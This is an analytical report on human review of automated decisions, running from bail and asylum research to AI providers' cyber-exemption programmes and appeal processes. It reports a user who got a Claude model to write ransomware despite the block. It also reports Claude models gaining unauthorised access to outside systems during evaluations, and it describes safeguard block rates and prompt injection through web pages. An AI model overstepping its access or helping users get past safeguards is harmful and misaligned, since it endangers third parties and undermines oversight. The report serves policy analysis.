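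Part of this range reflects differences between cases, since applicants' nationality and whether they have a lawyer often affect the result. But the judges probably account for much of it. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared how judges ruled on people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative, adjusting statistically for such differences between cases. In 14 of 19 courts, the most generous judge was at least four times as likely to grant asylum as the strictest. These figures are old, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report extreme differences between judges in studies of courts that assigned cases at random.

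Asylum decisions have since become much stricter. The national grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), and to 5.5% in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). One reason is that the government replaced much of the bench. In about two years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to 38% of those serving in late 2024. Of the 130 judges who stayed and decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the start, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases probably explain some of that rise.

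When judges deny 94% of claims, they have little room to disagree with each other, so an applicant's fate now depends less on which judge hears the case. The courts have become more consistent by that measure, but this is not evidence that their decisions have become more accurate. Researchers rarely learn what happened to people after the US refused them asylum, so the records cannot show whether the generous judges or the strict ones were more accurate. An AI provider could likewise make its reviewers almost perfectly consistent by pressuring them to refuse nearly everyone.

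### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The judges differed in how they used other information. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also relied too heavily on out-of-state addresses, which were weak predictors of misconduct.

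Extra information therefore helps only if it is relevant and the person knows how much weight to give it. Allegheny's screeners had evidence that did not come from the family, as did the HMRC staff who checked payroll records. An AI reviewer may learn no more from a user's fluent explanation than the judges learned from an out-of-state address.

Skill seems to be a lasting trait rather than luck. A judge's record in the first half of their cases predicted their record in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise. Skill was hard to predict from a judge's background, since years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group, though that estimate is imprecise.

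A provider therefore could not safely assume that its longest-serving staff would use override authority well. It also could not quickly identify the best reviewers from their results. The bail judges averaged about 110 overrides each, and the researchers still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A support agent limited to ten overrides a month would take almost a year to make that many.

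The selection problem also limits what staff can learn. Judges hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but they can't find out which detained defendants would have behaved. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the worse judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. This one-sided feedback may be why experience did not make judges better. None of these studies varied the feedback staff received, so the evidence that feedback matters is indirect.

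Incentives affect decisions even when the facts stay the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges feared less blame for a release that went wrong if the algorithm had recommended it. The same fear could discourage an AI company's reviewers from disagreeing with its classifier, especially if the company disciplines reviewers who allow misuse but never checks the legitimate requests they refuse.

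## Experiments on human reviewers

Court and agency records show what staff did with an algorithm's advice, while experiments also vary what reviewers see or how they work. In the best-known experiments, members of the public could not tell when a risk score was wrong. Professionals doing their own jobs were harder to sway, but only a trial in a Wisconsin court offers evidence that their independence led to better decisions.

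### Members of the public with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss court or commit a crime before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what each one had gone on to do. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw a prediction from software trained on past cases.

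The researchers scored each estimate as

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 70% for someone who behaved well therefore scores 0.51, and an estimate of 100% scores nothing. People without the software averaged 0.756, people who saw its predictions averaged 0.786, and the software alone averaged 0.807. The advice helped, but 64% of those who received it would have done better to copy it, and only 24% beat it.

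Participants misjudged their own performance, with the more confident ones tending to do worse. Their opinions of the software's accuracy had no detectable relationship to how accurate it had been on their cases. When the software gave a higher risk than people estimated unaided, participants moved 68% of the way towards its figure for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. This difference arose partly because they gave extra weight to facts such as prior convictions, which the software had already counted.

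In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then tested different ways of presenting the advice. Again on Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged loan applicants, with 40 cases each.

| What participants saw | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The software's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
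| The prediction, after making their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The prediction, then the true outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Software alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the software's prediction, but the improvement over just seeing the prediction was only about 1%. Some of that improvement was already present in their first estimates, which were better than those of people who never saw the software, probably because they had learned from its earlier predictions. Estimating first also removed about four-fifths of the racial gap in how much high risk scores influenced people. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered a prediction made no significant difference to accuracy.

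Telling participants the true outcome of each case made their estimates worse. After the first case, many began estimating 0% or 100%, which the scoring rule penalizes heavily when wrong. Feedback may still help reviewers who make yes-or-no decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay forecasters were considerably less accurate in studies that gave them no immediate feedback.

Participants in these experiments had a harder task than most reviewers in one respect. Each defendant's profile contained the software's five inputs plus race and gender, so participants had almost no information that the software lacked. The results suggest that people are bad at second-guessing a prediction when they have the same facts, but the experiments didn't test how well people do when they can gather more, for example by calling an employer.

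### Professionals at work

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge had to decide whether to release a person on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and in even-numbered cases staff gave the judge a printout with a recommendation and the scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge decided odd-numbered cases without the printout. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

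Random assignment makes the two groups comparable despite the selection problem, because both should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well on a promise alone. If judges released fewer of these people without bail in one group, they must have demanded bail from correspondingly more of them.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases from the trial. Judges agreed with the tool 70% of the time when they did not see its recommendation and 75% of the time when they did. Seeing it did not change their error rate. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced more errors than the judges made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved. A large language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judges, though today's models might not.

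The city bail judges in the previous section mostly did worse than their algorithm, so the two studies had opposite results. They concern different tools, and the Wisconsin judges had information from the police and sometimes the defence. The Wisconsin trial is the cleaner experiment, but it covers one county and its results are interim, from the first year. It still shows that letting people overrule a tool can prevent errors even when showing them the tool's advice achieves nothing.

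Lee and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with professional admissions officers at a selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. They built two models that predicted the university's admissions decisions about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

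The officers were clearly not just copying the score. However, the experiment cannot rule out an effect of just under one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by almost a quarter. The officers may have sensibly discounted small differences, or they may have hardly looked at the score. The score was also a rough guide to which files deserved attention rather than a verdict, and admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. The experiment is good evidence that professionals can resist a score they are shown, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a wrong one.

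Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory AI advice and found that they did not. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases regardless of which system produced it. If they had noticed the discrimination and objected to it, they should have followed the biased system less often. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission unit, added that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it. Making the system fairer therefore reduced bias more than relying on people to catch it.

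Professionals still seem less prone to automation bias than online workers overall. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that looked for the bias. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. Online workers often want to finish as many tasks as they can, and they lose little if a fictional defendant gets the wrong score.

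### Remedies for automation bias

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer has the best experimental support, but it doesn't always work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement first or delaying the advice reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three similar measures failed in an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

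This remedy would be awkward for an AI provider to apply, because a reviewer who opens a queue of blocked requests already knows that the classifier blocked them. To hide the classifier's verdict, the provider would have to mix in allowed requests.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. An explanation such as "This request resembles credential theft" gives a reviewer little to check, but highlighting the line of code that triggered the block might save some work.

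A remedy can also change how often people say yes without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine possible answers for themselves. Recommendations made people more willing to say yes but no better at distinguishing the cases, and experts were as susceptible as novices. In the break-even rule, such a shift moves a (the chance that a reviewer releases a legitimate request) and b (the chance that a reviewer releases misuse) in the same direction. A provider that looked only at how often its reviewers disagreed with the classifier could mistake this shift for better judgement.

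Showing reviewers how uncertain the machine is could have the same problem if it merely makes them distrust everything. People also don't reliably act on such warnings. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people relied on algorithms described as inaccurate, and trusted one that was described as accurate but gave random output.

Requiring written reasons is meant to make people think, but it also adds work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. The result adds to the case against the Home Office's practice of asking caseworkers to explain only rejections.

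A second reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer releases 80% of legitimate requests and 10% of misuse, and both must agree to a release. If their judgements are independent, they release 64% of the legitimate requests and 1% of the misuse. If the same forged contract convinces both, the second reviewer adds work but almost no protection.

*Venire* (2024) describes a system that reserves panel review for cases where it predicts, from past decisions, that an online community's moderators would disagree. Moderators who tried it while talking through their reasoning resolved difficult cases more confidently. Confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, given how Green and Chen's most confident participants performed, and the study was too small to be conclusive.

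A provider could also insert cases with known answers into the queue, some wrongful blocks and some real misuse. This would measure a and b directly and might keep reviewers alert, though reviewers who learned to recognise the planted cases could be careful only with those. Small tests would prove little about rare errors, because a reviewer who releases 3% of misuse has about a 5% chance of releasing none of 100 planted misuse cases.

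Testing reviewers matters more if reviewing erodes their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mainly watch a system lose practice at the work they are meant to check. It recommends monitoring overseers' performance.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability. But the behaviour of bail judges before elections suggests that accountability can also make reviewers defensive.

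### Reviewers of AI flags

Few published experiments seem to test content moderators in this way, and even fewer test people who review flags for AI misuse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes a similar lack of research on the biases of people who supervise advanced AI systems.

The closest comparison comes from advertising. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI models flagged possible faults in AI-generated product videos, and five in-house reviewers decided which flags to accept. They accepted 75% of the flags about how a product looked. When reviewers marked faults without seeing any flags, only 46% of the AI's product flags matched faults they had marked.

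That could be automation bias, but the videos reviewed with flags probably had more faults to begin with. The AI had flagged 70% of their scenes, compared with 47% in the blind test. The reviewers also rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation, so they were not agreeing with everything. But the flags did make reviewers' decisions more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when working blind. With the flags visible, that reviewer marked 59%, close to the 64% that other reviewers marked on the same adverts. A company could easily mistake such agreement for accuracy when it came from reviewers seeing the same flags.

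Anyone can see a misshapen product in an advert, but a misuse reviewer cannot see a user's intentions. On the other hand, a bail judge has to predict the future, while a misuse reviewer can often check a present fact, such as whether a client ordered a security test. The experiments therefore probably understate how well a reviewer can judge misuse with time to check such facts, and overstate how well the same person can judge it from the text alone. They also leave out users who try to deceive the reviewer.

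Working conditions should matter too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear-cut automation bias in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there were too few cases to be sure, and it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A provider should therefore not assume that a rushed support queue is safe.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

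In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, Chen's co-author, drew a much broader conclusion from the earlier research. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

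Green argues that these policies rely on people to do something they mostly cannot do. For example, London police officers who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. Later research offers some support. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

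The second part of the argument is that a government can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Two American state supreme courts accepted risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remained free to depart from them. HMRC's claim that its child benefit suspensions were not automated fits this pattern too. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can then blame the official who failed to catch it. An AI company could do the same by promising that "a human reviews every appeal" while giving the reviewer only two minutes and no evidence.

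Green's pessimism about human reviewers now looks too general. The Wisconsin judges were free to reject the tool's advice and made fewer errors than it did, and Allegheny's screeners caught many faulty scores. Green mentions the Allegheny study but gives more weight to contrary evidence, and the Wisconsin comparison came later. Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge that the algorithm lacked. Green and Chen's own participants also improved when they made an estimate first.

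The point about blame still stands, because a company can advertise human review whether or not its reviewers are any good. Green, who does not want to leave decisions to machines, proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. The approval requirement would be hard to apply to a private company's safeguards, but the evidence requirement would be easy to apply. A provider could test its reviewers on cases with known answers and publish the results before it cites human review as a protection for users.

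## Approved exemptions from AI safeguards

For cybersecurity work, Anthropic and OpenAI now make most of the override decision before a user sends a request, by checking who the user is and what work they do.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained in February that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered honest security work, because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can help either attackers or defenders.

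*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compared these schemes with banks' "know your customer" checks. Banks verify each customer's identity, learn their normal activity and watch risky customers more closely. They do this because US law made them liable for what criminals did with their services, whereas the AI companies designed their own checks.

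Anthropic began with two programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release widely. The original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security teams. OpenAI aimed for a wider group from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic merged its two programmes into one with three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

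### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic describes the tiers as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
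| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| People covered | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2 and differ mainly in how much the classifiers block. Anthropic tested this on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the classifiers on the public model stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

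An impostor with Defense Access would therefore still struggle to carry out a full attack, but one with Red Team Access would face almost no technical barrier to attacks like those in the test. So the Red Team tier depends heavily on vetting users before they get access and monitoring them afterwards.

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Malicious users can evade the last prohibition by not stating their intent. The safeguards may still mistakenly block approved users from work that their tier allows.

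### What applicants have to prove

To get Defense Access, individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Applicants also describe their security work. Organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, so a thief can use a stolen key until it expires. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

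Red Team Access requires more evidence. An in-house testing team must show that its company has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a paid bug-reporting scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide some proof of skill, such as certificates or a redacted test report.

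A testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, which can be an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such a proof must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

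Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. HMRC's payroll check worked for the same reason. But most of this evidence shows that applicants are skilled or established, not that they are honest. Anyone good enough at finding flaws to earn a CVE credit could probably exploit them too. Anthropic seems to rely mainly on the applicant's word that a system's owner agreed to a particular test.

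Red Team organisations must also attest that they control their testers' devices, restrict which outside systems those devices can reach, and run background checks. Specialized Access adds controls on devices and sign-in. Its applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government. Most companies that run critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because they defend their systems rather than attack them.

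The security conditions mainly protect against stolen accounts and rogue employees. Anthropic's software enforces some of these conditions by keeping an exemption inactive until the customer's settings comply, but it cannot enforce a background check this way.

Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Applicants who ask for a higher tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower one while Anthropic considers the rest of their request.

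### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access, which in principle stops a large customer from avoiding the review by paying. Payment still matters a little, because individuals need a paid plan and Anthropic limits its two higher tiers to Enterprise and developer accounts.

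Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must protect their account with a physical security key whose credentials nobody can copy. OpenAI may withdraw approval if a user turns this protection off. Turning it back on does not restore access, and the user must verify their identity again and reapply.

After approval, the customer's administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user must then turn on a switch, which is off by default, before sending a request. Programs that use OpenAI's developer interface must include a similar setting in the request.

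The Daybreak switch is mainly useful against accidents. If an approved user has left it off and asks the model to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to attack another computer, the normal safeguards still apply. The switch is no defence against a dishonest user or a thief, who can turn it on.

Blue approval relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI allows Daybreak only for internal work and directs companies with customer-facing products to a partner programme. Anthropic allows some work for clients but approves each service separately.

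### Who decides what

Both programmes divide the authority that a single reviewer would have had over a blocked request:

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations qualify | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
| Which employees get access | The customer's administrator | The customer's administrator |
| Whether a request gets relaxed safeguards | Depends on the user's role or workspace | The user, through a switch or setting |
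| What stays blocked | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Suppose the bank's penetration tester works for a firm with Red Team Access and Anthropic's approval to serve clients. The firm's administrator gives the tester a seat, the tester asks for the exploit, and the classifier lets the request through. Anthropic approved the firm, the administrator chose the tester, and the bank agreed to the test, but nobody approved this particular exploit. This lets the tester work quickly, but the tester could also use the exploit against a different bank without anyone noticing.

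Anthropic's administrators can add people without a new application, but in the two higher tiers they can add only members of the team named in the original application. Every administrator of a developer account counts towards the seat limit, and if the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the exemption until it removes someone. Defense Access is much looser. On Anthropic's Team plan, it automatically covers every user, including those who do no security work, and the administrator cannot narrow it.

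Anthropic vetted the organisation, but it may know little about the people the administrator adds later. Anthropic can withdraw an exemption at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so it has to be able to see what exempt users do.

### Why Anthropic requires human review of flags

By default, organisations in the Cyber Verification Program must let Anthropic keep their data and let people review the flags that automated monitoring raises. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Mythos-class models in June, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described specialists in the programme as accepting closer surveillance in return for models without their filters, though some filters remain.

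The break-even rule shows why this surveillance matters. Let p now be the share of approved accounts that belong to impostors. Suppose each honest account makes 500 useful requests a year that the normal safeguards would have blocked, and each impostor gets m harmful answers before the provider withdraws access. As before, c is the cost of one wrongful block and H is the harm from one harmful answer. Exemptions do more good than harm when

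(1 − p)·500·c > p·m·H.

If 1% of exempt accounts belong to impostors, and each exemption allows 500 answers a year that would otherwise be blocked, exemptions are worthwhile only if one harmful answer does less harm than 99 wrongful blocks. Catching impostors after five harmful answers would raise that limit to 9,900, while vetting that halved the number of impostors would raise it only from 99 to 199. But reviewers can't take back an answer, so fast monitoring doesn't protect against requests where a single answer could cause a disaster. The provider has to keep blocking those requests for everyone.

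Anthropic's condition excludes many customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers AI models from several developers, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. A bank whose security team uses Claude through Bedrock therefore cannot normally get an exemption there, however strong its application.

Under the current exception, organisations that Anthropic has already excused from data retention can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic presumably trusts these organisations more, but it will have less evidence to examine if one of them misuses the model.

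Anthropic plans to open the programme to more Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which a customer's own staff review the flags. Those reviewers have good reason to stop a rogue colleague or someone using a stolen account. They would be much less likely to report misconduct that their employer ordered.

OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock, but customers still need OpenAI's approval. Companies that use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud services apply to Anthropic for an exemption. On Google's Agent Platform, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. In each case the cloud company sells access to the model, while the developer decides who gets the exemption.

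### Exemptions for biology research

Biologists waited longer for an exemption. In August 2026 Anthropic said its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use its Opus models for now. It was developing an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply.

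A cybersecurity exemption does not relax the biology safeguards. This limits the damage from a mistaken approval, because someone who deceives the cybersecurity reviewers doesn't also gain access to dangerous biology. It also lets Anthropic use different experts for each field, since someone who can judge a penetration testing firm may know nothing about virology.

The August change to Fable 5's biology classifier probably helped more biologists than the first exemptions did, and nobody had to apply for it. When a safeguard blocks a lot of harmless work, correcting it may be better than exempting people one by one.

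### Small firms and independent researchers

Freelance penetration testers lose most from the rule that only organisations can apply for the higher tiers. OpenAI has given some individuals Red access as an exception, but a freelancer with only Blue access gets no relaxed safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models. Anthropic's Defense Access gives individuals its newest Mythos model, but with safeguards that blocked most of the test attacks.

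Even the lower tier may be harder to enter than it looks. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that the tier was open to researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's instructions don't list such a record as a requirement, but a newcomer without one may find it harder to describe convincing security work.

A freelancer could set up a company, and one recent CVE credit in its name would match Anthropic's description of a testing firm. The company would still have to attest to background checks and device controls, which make little sense for a business with one employee.

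The companies have some reason to treat organisations differently from individuals. An established firm has a reputation to lose and records that outsiders can check, while a criminal could open several individual accounts using other people's identities. But the rules also exclude skilled people because they have no employer.

Anthropic's main response is to offer its models' results without direct access to the models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches, but the customer cannot prompt the Mythos model that runs the scan. At launch, only Enterprise customers could use this option, though the company also announced $35 million in credits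 for open-source security. It has since offered free scans to open-source projects, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to cyber defence when it started Trusted Access.

A product that returns only patches works well for a volunteer who maintains free software and wants its flaws fixed. It is a poor fit for a freelance penetration tester because it cannot supply proof that an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the tester's client may want.

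### AI companies as gatekeepers

When OpenAI expanded its programme, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. But any approval process does this to some extent, and OpenAI favours applicants who could strengthen the wider field. It also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

Approved users can also lose access because of the company's mistakes. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. This could interrupt a researcher's project even if the researcher had done nothing wrong.

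Anthropic's top tier gives the US government some influence too. A European power company that wants the least restricted Claude model to test its own grid must go through a review in which US officials take part. Anthropic does not say who decides if it and the officials disagree.

Published criteria are a clear improvement on Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic chose its partners. An applicant who knows that a certificate or a CVE credit counts can get one. In February, OpenAI expected that many providers would soon offer capable models, including some that anyone can download. If so, refusal by one company will be less of an obstacle to both honest researchers and attackers.

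### Misuse by approved accounts

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity checks and questions about an applicant's work "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company uses them alongside its other safeguards.

Helton's experience shows how both the vetting of applicants and the remaining blocks on approved users can fail. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days after Helton applied in April 2026, but warned that it would still block activities such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Helton then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware and concluded that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust". This was one person's test of an earlier version of the programme. Todd reports that in the current Red Team tier, Anthropic blocks attempts to deploy ransomware as they happen.

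An exemption can also lead to unintended harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside partner's faulty setup had connected the models to the internet.

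These incidents happened during evaluations, not ordinary customers' work, but an approved penetration tester could make a similar mistake. One took place in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search had missed some of the records. Later review may therefore take months to uncover harm. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify before every evaluation that the model is isolated, and must monitor it continuously. The Red Team tier's restrictions on network connections guard against the same kind of accident.

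### Results so far

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from Project Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some of the partners. But Anthropic picked the partners for their importance, so their results are weak evidence of how a much larger group of approved users will perform.

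Finding a flaw also protects no one until it is fixed. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Todd cites Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, who separately analyzed Anthropic's public record of disclosed flaws. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic reported, 2,736 were in the record, and only 202 of those were marked as fixed. The true number of repairs may be higher, but Anthropic said in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

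Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its partners. This is reassuring about the flaws that defenders reported, but it is not evidence that approved accounts are rarely misused. A criminal who used an exemption to find a flaw would keep it secret, so it would not appear among the 300. Better evidence would be how many approved accounts each company later removed for misuse and how many legitimate applicants it turned away. Neither company seems to publish these figures.

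## Appeals against blocked requests and banned accounts

Most users have no exemption, so they can challenge a safeguard only after it has blocked their request or banned their account. The large AI companies let people appeal bans, but they don't promise to reconsider individual blocked requests.

### Who decides an appeal

Anthropic charges users for requests that some of Opus 5's classifiers, including the biology one, block before the model has written anything. The stated purpose is to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge makes it more expensive for an attacker to try thousands of wordings, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked also has to pay it.

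Users can appeal account bans through a formal process. The table draws on Anthropic's help pages, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* and Microsoft's *Appeals*.

| Company | How a user appeals | Who reviews the appeal | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A form that appears after logging in to the banned account | Its Safeguards team | None given; currently slower than normal |
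| OpenAI | A link in the ban notice, an online form or email | "Our team" | 10 business days for UK users, longer for complex cases |
| Google | A link in the restriction notice | Not stated | None given |
| Microsoft | Instructions in the notice, within six months | Human reviewers | About 14 days |

Microsoft makes the clearest commitment. It says human reviewers will re-examine the reason for the decision and consider any new information. But these are its general moderation rules, and it may handle appeals about its AI products differently.

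OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a decision, and warns that people who misuse the complaints process may face action themselves. In its EU report for 2024, however, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations, and that human agents had usually reviewed the underlying violations too. It is unclear whether both are still true. Anthropic names the responsible team but doesn't say whether a person reads every appeal.

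The stakes may be higher at Google, where repeated violations of its AI policy can lead to restrictions on the user's whole account, which may include their email and photos. In a forum post titled *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a developer reported waiting more than 14 days for a reply that Google had promised within two business days. The developer also couldn't buy a support plan to get a faster reply. One complaint is weak evidence of how long people usually wait.

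Anthropic limits the harm of a ban by letting banned users log in to delete their account and usually to export their data, though it may withhold some of the data depending on the violation.

### Anthropic's appeal figures

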